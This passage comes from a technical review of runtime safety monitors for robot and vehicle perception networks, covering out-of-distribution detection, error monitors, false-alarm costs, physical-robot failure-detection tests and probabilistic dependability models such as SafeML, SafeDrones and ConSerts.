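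*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 further settings. A classifier trained with the unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no monitor that lacked those examples closed the gap. In the same paper, one monitor for scanned documents scored 0.326, well below chance, because memos, the class meant to be unfamiliar, were still in the training data. The score was 0.911 after the memos were removed and the network was retrained. A robot developer would make the same mistake by testing a monitor on "unfamiliar" cyclists without first removing cyclists from the training images.

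In the dog example, it makes no difference whether monitors are scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs or on detecting errors. A dog labelled "cat" is both unfamiliar and wrong, and a monitor that relies on the overlapping features will miss it either way. The choice does matter for the many ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes, which networks are unsure about. Li and colleagues count alarms on these photographs as mistakes because the images are in distribution, but a robot's engineers might welcome the alarms because unsure answers are more often wrong. The case against using confidence as a monitor is therefore strong for detecting unfamiliar inputs but much weaker for detecting errors.

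Li and colleagues also tested some obvious remedies. In one, they added an "anything else" class to a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The network then handled bottles and cans well but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines than cups. In another, they trained the network to be unsure about a large set of outliers. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Developers usually want a network to ignore fog, but the better it does so, the harder it is to detect fog from the network's features.

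Theory supports only part of this pessimism. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs in general, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Learning becomes possible with enough familiar data if the two are always at least a fixed distance apart. Thick smoke may well be that far from a sunny street, but the dogs were not that far from the cats, at least in that network's features.

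### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

Dario and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2022 argument against relying on OOD detection, give OOD monitors a separate role. They defend rejecting unfamiliar images as a precaution, even when the network might have been right, and accept a high rejection rate because badly corrupted images are fairly rare in practice.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, holds only for the conditions it describes. Even if a robot detects every pedestrian in a kind of smoke that nobody tested, its developers had no grounds for expecting it to. On this view, an alarm is justified whenever developers lack evidence that the network will work, whether or not its answer turns out to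 be right. The precaution works best where stopping does little harm and unfamiliar inputs are rare. It works less well in a city full of unfamiliar turquoise bollards, or for a drone, which cannot simply stop in flight.

Another reply is that nobody can train a monitor on errors that have not happened yet. Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet, an add-on that learns from a classifier's training images to predict whether the classifier's answers are right. On wildlife photographs that differed from the training set, the average error rate among accepted answers was 14.4% with ConfidNet and 7.0% with the classifier's own confidence. ConfidNet did slightly better than confidence on shifted medical images (13.2% against 14.3%), so learned predictors can help on shifted data, but not reliably. These results are a stronger argument against training a monitor on known errors than against using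 errors to score one, since Guérin and colleagues fitted their monitors without any examples of unsafe inputs. Still, a test can include only the errors that its designers thought to provoke.

One can also use both kinds of evidence. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that, if one knew all the probabilities, the best rule would reject an input when

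r(x) + c × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > ε

r(x) is the expected loss from the network's errors if the input is familiar, and g(x) is the input's probability among unfamiliar inputs divided by its probability among familiar ones. π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, c is the extra loss from answering an unfamiliar input instead of rejecting it, and ε is the loss from rejecting a familiar input. Suppose the loss from an error is 1, c is 1, ε is 0.2 and π is 0.01.

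| Input | r(x) | g(x) | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a pedestrian | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Familiar street, blurred figure | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Reject |
| Strange scene, confident answer | 0.05 | 20 | 0.25 | Reject |

A monitor that used only g(x) and rejected only strange scenes would accept the blurred figure, and one that used only r(x) would accept the strange scene. The proof does not settle the dispute, because it assumes the precautionary view by assigning the penalty c to every answer to an unfamiliar input, right or wrong. It therefore cannot account for the harmless bollard. It also requires the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. In practice, monitors add two imperfect scores. Franc and colleagues report that this consistently beat single scores, whereas Li and colleagues found that simply adding Mahalanobis distance and confidence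 helped some networks on one unfamiliar set and gave no clear advantage on two others.

Dario and colleagues instead run the monitors in series, with the OOD monitor first. On their corrupted runway images, the error monitor missed most of the network's errors. They suggest that corruption disrupts both the network and the error monitor, which uses the network's features. Removing obviously strange images first leaves the error monitor with inputs it handles better, but running both monitors produces more false alarms. If the first monitor wrongly rejects 5% of all inputs and the second alone would wrongly reject 3%, the pair wrongly rejects between 5% and 8%.

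### Which disagreements change the design?

Some of the dispute is over terminology. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) redefines "in-distribution" to cover only images on which the model's prediction meets human expectations, which is close to model scope. One of the definitions in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the task as detecting inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". If a network fails to learn a traffic sign because of how its developers trained it, Hodge and colleagues call the sign out of distribution with respect to the model, while Dario and colleagues would call the result an in-distribution error if the training images covered the sign. A robot's Mahalanobis monitor with a given threshold raises its alarm on the same frames whichever term is used.

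Other disagreements affect what an engineer should build. Scoring a monitor on the network's errors requires labeled test images, the network's answer to each, and a new test whenever the developers retrain the network. An engineer who accepts the dog example should also want at least one monitor that does not depend on the perception network's features, such as a lidar check for solid objects or a separately trained image encoder.

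The two kinds of alarm also require different responses. Yang and colleagues note that detecting new classes is still useful for systems that keep learning, because it identifies images worth collecting. An image of a turquoise bollard is worth collecting, but the robot does not need to stop if the network has located the bollard correctly.

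## How many dangerous inputs do monitors catch, and at what cost?

A monitor's catch rate means little without the number of correct answers it rejects, because a monitor that rejects every image catches every error. Dario and colleagues counted both the errors caught and the correct answers rejected for their runway detector.

### Runways on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues used YOLOv5-n, a small network fast enough to run on board, as the detector. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, tuned it on 1,458 images of five others, and tested it on 2,212 images of another 79. Each image shows exactly one runway. No runway appears in more than one set, because images of the same runway are so alike that a network could score well on the test by memorizing its training images.

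An image counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a box that matches no runway. By that rule the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. (The reported recall of 78.1% would mean misses on 21.9%, so the two figures do not quite agree.)

The ODD, OOD and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors ran in series, as described earlier. Write f(xᵢ) for the network's answer to image i, yᵢ for the true answer, and m(xᵢ) = 1 if the monitor rejects the image. Over n images,

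- safety gain = (1/n) × the number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1
- residual hazard = (1/n) × the number with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0
- availability cost = (1/n) × the number with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1

The first two always add up to the network's error rate, which is 20.2% here. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among accepted |
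|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of the images to do it. The error rate on the images they accepted was 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% with no monitor. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors.

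The OOD monitor did about as well as chance. It rejected about 423 images, and the model's predictions were wrong on 91 of them. A random selection of that size would include about 85 wrong predictions, give or take seven. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not make predictions on the accepted images any more reliable. The OMS monitor was clearly better than chance, since the predictions were wrong on 38% of the images it rejected.

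The three monitors' combined safety gain is weak evidence that they complement each other. Dario and colleagues infer that they do because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But three monitors that picked their images independently of one another would have gained about 10.2 points, slightly more than the 9.7 observed, so monitors that rejected images at random would look just as complementary.

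The availability lost to the ODD monitor is easier to defend. The monitor rejects inputs from aircraft outside the approach cone, where the designers never promised that the network would work, and these rejections count as lost availability whenever the network's answer was correct. Less availability should be lost on real approaches flown mostly inside the cone. Dario and colleagues still conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

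### Runways on corrupted images

They then altered the same 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor had nothing new to detect. The table shows the OOD monitor's results on its own.

| Images | Network wrong | OOD monitor rejected | Wrong among rejected | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% |
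| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 15.3% |
| Dense fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 31% | 32.7% |
| Medium defocus | 42.1% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 82% | 0% |

Rejecting every image makes sense under heavy noise, because the network is wrong four times out of five. The monitor also discarded nearly all the images with dense fog, which is harder to justify because the network still found the runway correctly in 70.7% of them.

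The monitor missed frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. At medium strength, the blur almost doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about the same share of images as it did without blur. The monitor caught 6.0 of the 38.6 percentage points of error, fewer than the 7.5 that random rejection at the same rate would have caught. This is probably because the blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges within their usual ranges.

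The OMS monitor lost its advantage on noisy images. Under medium noise, the network was wrong on 60% of all images but on only 20% of the images the OMS monitor rejected. Missed runways would explain this, because when the network misses a runway, the monitor has no predicted box to check.

### Fog and foreign roads

Schmidt and colleagues tested their covariate-shift detector on a different task. They trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, then measured how well the detector distinguished Cityscapes images from those in five other datasets. The error rate in the last column is the share of one group that the detector misclassifies when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

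| Image set | What differs from Cityscapes | AUROC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.999 | 0.3% |
| A2D2 | A minor change of setting | 0.999 | 0.6% |
| Indian Driving Dataset | A major change of setting | 0.998 | 0.8% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | Artificial rain on Cityscapes images | 0.991 | 4.5% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Artificial fog on Cityscapes images | 0.845 | 64% |

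These scores come from a smooth density model of the network's features. Averaging the network's own uncertainty over the image worked far worse. For the U3HS network, this average gave an AUROC of 0.095 on Indian roads, which means it was lower for the Indian street than for the familiar one in about nine out of ten pairs of images.

To see whether the weak result on fog mattered, Schmidt and colleagues varied the fog's density β so that visibility fell from about 600 m to 150 m. They compared the detector's scores with how well two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, labelled the pixels. They measured labelling quality by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, where 100 is perfect. The last column comes from their foggy version of Lost & Found, a dataset of stray objects on roads.

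| β per metre | AUROC, Cityscapes | Overlap, Prior2Former | Overlap, U3HS | AUROC, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.678 | 75.8 | 58.8 | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 0.872 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 0.703 |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 68.5 | 51.9 | 0.882 |

As the fog thickened, detection improved and labelling got worse. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations between the two above 0.92 in magnitude, but each is calculated from only three points. With three points, two unrelated quantities would reach a correlation of 0.97 in magnitude about one time in six. Both quantities also depend on the fog by design, so the correlations do not show that the detector can pick out the particular images a network gets wrong.

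The paper's argument that light fog does little harm holds for labelling familiar things, but light fog greatly weakened the search for unknown obstacles in one of the two networks. To catch 95% of the pixels belonging to such obstacles, U3HS had to wrongly flag 26.1% of ordinary pixels in clear air and 45.4% in the lightest fog. Prior2Former was unaffected. The fog detector scored only 0.605 in the lightest fog, not far above guessing.

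The detector also missed small sensor faults. It responded to white boxes painted over the image, but not reliably when they covered less than about 0.7% of it. The distant pedestrian in the earlier pixel-distance example fills 0.3% of the image, so a box could hide that person completely without raising an alarm.

### The camera or the hazard?

The three best scores in the first table are for image sets recorded with other cameras, and the two lower ones are for altered Cityscapes images. Schmidt and colleagues suggest differing cameras as the likely reason for the slightly lower score on rain. Every camera has its own lens, colour balance and compression, and a network's features may carry traces of all three. A detector that recognised only the camera could score almost perfectly on ACDC without responding to snow or darkness. Schmidt and colleagues chose A2D2 as a minor shift, so its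 near-perfect score fits this explanation well.

It cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector scored 0.985 on dense fog when the camera stayed the same. But that fog was simulated, and the simulation may have left its own traces in the images.

A fairer test would compare clear and foggy images from the same camera in the same streets. Researchers could run such a test with ACDC, which includes clear-weather photographs of the places it shows in bad weather. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) partly does this by splitting single datasets into clear and adverse weather, but it warns that natural weather still varies with scene content and recording conditions. For one dataset, its main test also leaves out light adverse weather because the boundary with normal conditions is ambiguous. This makes the scores cleaner but removes the cases that would be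 hardest for a robot.

On the delivery robot, a detector of this kind might raise constant false alarms after a technician fits a new camera, then fail to detect the first thin fog of autumn.

### What 1% means over an hour

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor checking a camera that records 30 frames a second raises 1,080 false alarms in an hour's 108,000 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each run lasts a second, the robot is interrupted 36 times an hour, or once every 100 seconds, which is still far too often if it stops each time.

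Errors are also much rarer in real use than in the runway test. Suppose the network is dangerously wrong in one frame in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those frames. It then raises about ten true alarms an hour alongside the 1,080 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

To raise only one false alarm an hour, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0009% per frame if frames were independent, or 0.03% if false alarms came in one-second runs. Few published tests come near either figure. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports AUROCs of up to 0.98 on autonomous vessels and 0.96 on mobile robots, using data other than camera images. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, the mobile-robot monitor rejected at least 6% of familiar ones, which is at least 216 false alarms an hour at one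 check a second.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark built from everyday driving with driver assistance, measures the share of moments when drivers took back control that a model can predict with one false alarm allowed per hour. The best model predicted 28%. Its median earliest warning came 3.0 seconds ahead, the longest lead time the test measured. Drivers take back control for many reasons besides perception errors, so this is indirect evidence about perception monitors, but it gives a realistic idea of how much they can detect when false alarms are kept rare.

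### Tests on physical robots

Most recent tests on physical robots involve arms and mobile manipulators. Agia tested the Sentinel monitor on a mobile robot that pushed a chair into place. He scored the monitor's two checks, separately and together, on ten failed and ten successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
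| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

This is a good result, but the sample is very small. A monitor that catches 74% of failures in the long run would still catch all ten about one time in 20. Even a monitor with a long-run false-alarm rate of 39% would also raise at most one false alarm about one time in 20.

Monitors that look only for unfamiliar images can raise false alarms when robots are succeeding. In a simulated test, Agia changed the size of a box that two robots had to close, and they still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared image features with those of familiar runs raised an alarm in every successful run. The best version of Agia's check on plans raised an alarm in 7% of the successful runs.

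In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such alarms with FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only when it finds both unfamiliar features and a wide spread among the plans that the policy samples. To detect unfamiliar features, they trained one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, using only successful runs, so that the imitation gets worse on features unlike those runs. FIPER scores both signs and adds up each score over a short window of time. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair.

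The table gives averages over all five tasks for different ways of combining the two signs and setting the thresholds. The last column is the time of the first alarm in the failures caught, as a share of the time allowed.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Cautious band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signs | Varies over time | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
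| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either sign | Varies over time | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

Each step toward earlier alarms also brings more false alarms. Römer and colleagues prefer the second row, where about a third of successful runs set off an alarm. They suggest that requiring only one sign may suit robots that could hurt people, but a robot that stops in 57% of its successful runs would get little done.

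The evidence from physical robots is thinner than the number of papers suggests. Römer and colleagues reused Agia's chair data. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), each physical task has 20 successful runs and ten failures of each kind, and the threshold is the highest score among 19 other successes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) covers six physical tasks with about 80 runs per policy, but the rival monitors were too slow to run live, so the comparison used replays.

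Replays don't show what the robot would have done after the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which running a whole driving system in simulation exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed. A few monitors have run live, including the one in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), which checks gauge readings on a four-legged Spot robot.

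### Does the alarm come before the failure?

In many of these tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. Failed runs are longer, so a timer can distinguish them from successful ones. In one pair of chair-pushing runs, the success ended at step 16 and the failure at step 48. A timer set from the lengths of earlier successes, using no sensor data, raised its alarm at step 24 and so classified both runs correctly.

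Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, ran such a timer through FIPER's own calibration and scoring. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column counts only runs still going at a quarter of the longest run's length, where the timer can do no better than guess.

| Task | Timer | FIPER | FIPER at a quarter |
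|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.547 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.601 |
| Pushing a T-shape (simulated) | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Folding a rope (physical) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 1.000 | 0.969 | Too few runs |

The timer matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. It scored 0.90 on Sentinel's chair runs, against 0.95 for the vision-language model, a gap well within the uncertainty of 20 runs. To confirm the cause, Li, Fan and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes and changed only the rule for ending them. The timer scored 0.965 when episodes stopped at success and 0.500 when every episode ran for the same time.

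The monitors still have some use. Römer and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and gave less credit for late alarms. On that measure, the timer did clearly worse than FIPER on two tasks, including the rope, and never significantly better. A timer works well for detecting a stalled robot, but it cannot warn of a collision two seconds into a run, and high accuracy in these tests is not evidence that a monitor can.

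The reported alarm times don't show how much warning a monitor gives. FIPER's first alarm in failed rope runs came on average a third of the way through the time allowed, but an alarm is early only if the robot loses the rope afterwards. Measuring the warning time requires someone to mark when each failure began. The surgical-robot study marked when failures began, but counted only alarms at or after that moment as detections. Agia says that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them.

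An average alarm time can also make a monitor look better than it is by leaving out the failures it missed. If a monitor catches half of the failures, each 20% of the way through the run, its average alarm time is 20% by the measure Römer and colleagues use. *ReAP* (2026) counts each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, which would raise the average to 60%.

Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that images can give a useful warning before failures begin. In their largest test on new simulated episodes, adding images to a monitor that already used the robot's movements and commands raised its AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile gain.

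On the road, a monitor may have very little time to react. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) replays a real incident in which an automated car's lane estimates went wrong for a few frames as an oncoming vehicle passed. The car began to drift 167 milliseconds after the other vehicle had cleared it, and left its road corridor within 400 milliseconds. A monitor that waits for six abnormal frames at ten frames a second needs 600 milliseconds.

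## How does a perception alarm enter an estimate of the whole robot's dependability?

Even a correct and timely alarm covers only the camera's most recent images. Whether the robot should continue also depends on its battery, motors, position estimate, radio link and task, and on whether a mistake could hurt anyone nearby. To assess the whole robot, engineers therefore combine the alarm with other evidence in a larger model.

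Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, split this model into two parts. One tracks what the robot can currently do, given the health of its components and sensors. The other estimates how much harm a mistake could cause in the current situation. Doubt about a camera image can enter both parts, so engineers have to separate them carefully or they may count it twice.

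The older approach is to design for the worst case, which would make a delivery robot drive slowly down an empty street in case a hidden child stepped out. A robot that estimates risk at runtime can tolerate some faults in low-risk situations.

### Unusual images and failing parts

SESAME, an EU-funded research project (2021–2023), built such a model for teams of robots. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva et al., 2025) describes how SESAME's tools SafeML, SafeDrones, SINADRA and ConSerts work together on search-and-rescue drones.

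SafeML measures how far a batch of recent images lies from a reference set of training images. It compares whole distributions, for example with the Wasserstein distance. For a single measurement and two samples of equal size n, one sorts both samples and averages the gaps between values of the same rank:

W = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose four training images have brightness values of 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the four latest images have 80, 100, 130 and 150. Both sets average 115, but pairing the values in order gives gaps of 20, 10, 10 and 20, so W, the average gap, is 15. To judge whether 15 is large, SafeML draws many random samples from the training data and counts how many lie at least that far away. If 3 in 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.003. As *Keep your Distance* (2022) explains, the user must still choose the distance above which the robot should stop relying on the network.

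SafeDrones estimates the chance that the drone itself will fail. Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *SafeDrones*, start from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure of the whole drone back to failures of its parts. Their full tree has nine branches, including propulsion, energy, communication, navigation and obstacle avoidance. If any one of three failures would bring the drone down, and the failures are independent, then

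P(drone fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With probabilities of 5% for the battery, 2% for the motors and 1% for the processor, the total is 7.8%.

Sensor readings update these probabilities during the flight. The battery model has four charge levels, each with its own chances of moving to a worse state, and a sudden drop in charge moves the model straight to a lower level. For the processor, the expected time to failure shrinks with heat:

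MTTF = MTTF_ref × exp(−(E/k)(1/T_ref − 1/T))

T is the temperature in kelvin, E is an activation energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. With the paper's values, a processor that lasts 1,000 hours on average at 29 °C would last about 340 hours at 60 °C.

### Risk in the situation, and conditional guarantees

SINADRA accounts for the situation around the robot. Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed it for autonomous vehicles, and it uses a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities. On a search drone, it estimates how serious it would be if the detector had missed someone.

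For example, suppose SafeML reports unfamiliar images, and the detector misses 30% of people under such conditions. The drone has just scanned two areas and found nobody. Before the scan, the chance that someone was there was 20% for a collapsed house and 1% for an open field. If p is that prior chance and m the miss rate, the chance that someone is still there is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

This comes to 7.0% for the house and 0.3% for the field. The image alarm is the same in both places, but the drone should probably rescan the house and move on from the field.

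ConSerts, short for conditional safety certificates, turn all this evidence into promises. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, illustrate them with two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. The following truck can guarantee a safe distance at the smallest gap only if three conditions hold:

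- the radio delay stays below 300 milliseconds
- the truck's measurement of its own speed is healthy
- the leading truck guarantees its reported speed to within 2 km/h

If the leader's wheel-speed sensor fails, the leader can guarantee its speed only to within 4 km/h, so the follower switches to a weaker guarantee with a larger gap. At 80 km/h and the hardest braking the paper allows for, a 2 km/h error in the leader's speed changes its braking distance by about 1.2 m, and a 4 km/h error changes it by about 2.5 m.

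Safety engineers write and check these rules before the robot goes into service. At runtime the robot only evaluates "and" and "or", which makes the logic easy to verify. But every condition is either true or false, so a small change in SafeML's distance near the threshold can remove a guarantee, just as a small drop in confidence can remove a pedestrian from a detector's list of objects.

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) tried a graded alternative, feeding SafeML's alarm into a Bayesian network for a simulated line of vehicles that read speed-limit signs. With normal speed and distance readings and no alarm, the network assigned a 4% probability to its "critical" state, in which the vehicle should fall back to simpler cruise control. An alarm with otherwise normal readings raised this to 54%,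 so in practice one alarm decided the outcome almost as a yes-or-no rule would.

The same happened in two cases where the alarm was false because the vehicle had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider this harmless because the fallback is mild, which may be true if false alarms are occasional. But they tested SafeML mostly on signs that the classifier had misread, so the results do not show how often ordinary signs would trigger it. The paper also states the alarm rule inconsistently. Its formula flags an image if any of three colour channels looks unusual at the 1% level, but one sentence in the text requires all three. If the channels were independent, the first rule would flag about 3% of ordinary images and the second would flag one in a million.

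### One search mission, step by step

Nikolaou and colleagues put the SESAME tools on three DJI Matrice 300 drones searching an area for people. The evidence flows as follows:

1. Each drone scans its own strip, and a small neural network looks for people in the video.
2. SafeML compares recent images with the training images. A companion tool, DeepKnowledge, checks the activity of the network's neurons.
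3. SINADRA combines this uncertainty with the situation to estimate how serious a missed person would be.
4. SafeDrones updates the chance of a hardware failure.
5. Each drone's ConSert combines its hardware reliability with the accuracy of its position estimate. SafeML counts here too, because it bears on whether the drone can navigate by camera. The result is one of five options, from continuing with capacity for extra tasks to an emergency landing.
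6. A ConSert for the whole mission checks whether the drones that remain can finish the search, and redistributes the work if necessary.

In one test, a drone flew high enough for the combined uncertainty to exceed a limit of 90%. The system sent it lower, where the uncertainty fell to about 75% and search accuracy was 99.8%. In another, a drone's battery dropped from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. The drone returned to base for a new battery without the SESAME tools, but with them it kept flying and finished at about 510 seconds, which raised availability from 80% to 91%. In a third test, the system detected falsified messages to a drone, and a neighbouring drone helped it land without GPS. Nikolaou and colleagues used both field flights and simulation but do not report the results separately, and the battery fault closely matches a simulated one in the SafeDrones paper.

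These tests show that the tools can exchange evidence and change what a drone does, but the main numbers are hard to interpret. Nikolaou and colleagues give no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The uncertainty score cannot be a probability of error, because a detector with a 75% chance of being wrong would not be right 99.8% of the time. A model that multiplied this score by the severity of missing a person would produce a meaningless result.

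The gain in availability came from accepting more risk, because the drone could keep flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%. If that estimate were well calibrated, nine out of ten drones in the same condition would fail. Aslansefat and colleagues used the same threshold in 2022 and noted that safety experts should set it for each mission. An acceptable limit would have to be far lower for flights over a town.

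### Including the chance of unfamiliar input

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, predicted how a network would perform under a different mix of conditions from its tests. They divided the possible conditions into regions and reweighted the test results:

dependability = Σ P(region in use) × success rate in that region

One study ran 100,000 simulations of a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. It then predicted the robot's performance under four new mixtures of obstacle speeds and goals, and each prediction was within two percentage points of the observed result. The study counted collisions separately from harmless failures to reach the goal, which a single accuracy figure would have combined. But the method requires knowing how often each region of the input space occurs, and nobody can list the regions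 of all possible street images in the same way.

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use just two regions, familiar and shifted, and estimate how common shift is from an OOD detector's recent alarms. If the network is right on 95% of familiar images and 60% of shifted ones, and 10% of images are shifted, its overall accuracy is

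0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915

or 91.5%. A developer who quoted only the ordinary test result would put it at 95%.

An imperfect detector biases this figure. Suppose it catches 80% of shifted images and raises false alarms on 10% of familiar ones. The share of images with an alarm is then

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.17

Treating every alarm as a real shift gives an accuracy of about 89%, which is too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula removes the bias if the detector's error rates are known:

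share shifted = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 0.10, which restores the 91.5%.

The correction also magnifies noise. With 100 independent images, the typical error in the estimated share is about 5 percentage points for this detector and about 25 points for a weak one that catches 60% of shifts with a 40% false-alarm rate. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a robot would need many more than 100. Using a longer record makes the estimate less noisy but slower to change when the robot drives into smoke.

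The 91.5% is an average over time, which a robot cannot use directly to decide about the current image. After an alarm from the detector above, the chance that the image is shifted is 0.08/0.17, or 47%, and the network's expected accuracy is about 79%. Without an alarm, its expected accuracy is about 94%. Both accuracy figures assume that within each condition, shifted or unshifted, the network is equally accurate whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

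Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five image collections, without a robot, mixing familiar and shifted images to imitate deployment. Their accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. This was much better than assuming ordinary test accuracy when shift was common, but usually no better when shift was rare. The shifts were severe, which made ordinary test accuracy an easy baseline to beat. On images from wildlife cameras, for example, accuracy fell from 91% to 31%.

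They also attached a cost to each outcome, which turns an accuracy estimate into an estimate of risk. In a medical imaging example, a system without alarms cost more than always asking a clinician once about 40% of the images were shifted. With alarms that called in a clinician, that threshold rose to about 90%. For a robot, the cost of a missed person would have to change with the surroundings, as it does in SINADRA.

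*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines distribution shift, the environment and component failures in one risk estimate. The evidence comes from simulated cars and a simulated underwater vehicle.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

These models often treat pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose two monitors with the error rates above both raise an alarm. The chance of a real shift rises to 88% if their errors are independent, but stays at 47% if the second monitor repeats the first. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous when both monitors stay silent, because the chance of an undetected shift is 0.5% if they are independent but 2.4% if they are copies. SafeML and DeepKnowledge examine the same camera images, so silence from both is probably weaker evidence against a shift than silence from two independent monitors.

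Backups can share a weakness too. A SESAME drone that loses GPS can navigate with its own camera or have neighbouring drones locate it. The neighbours also rely on cameras, along with another neural network, so smoke could disable both methods at once.

Reliability tables also go out of date. SafeDrones uses fixed failure rates for motors and batteries, which may be wrong for a drone after two years of heavy use. The accuracy table needs new measurements whenever developers retrain the network or replace the camera. Even an up-to-date table can be too coarse if it gives a single figure for "accuracy under shift". In the medical example, the network was right on 87% of familiar images, but on 71%, 74% and 33% of images from three unfamiliar collections.

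The most serious problem arises when the monitor fails in the same conditions as the network. Return to the network with 95% and 60% accuracy, which is wrong on 8.5% of all images. If the monitor misses 20% of its errors in every condition, undetected errors make up 1.7% of images. But if the monitor misses 20% of the errors on familiar images and 80% of those on shifted ones, the total is

0.90 × 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.041

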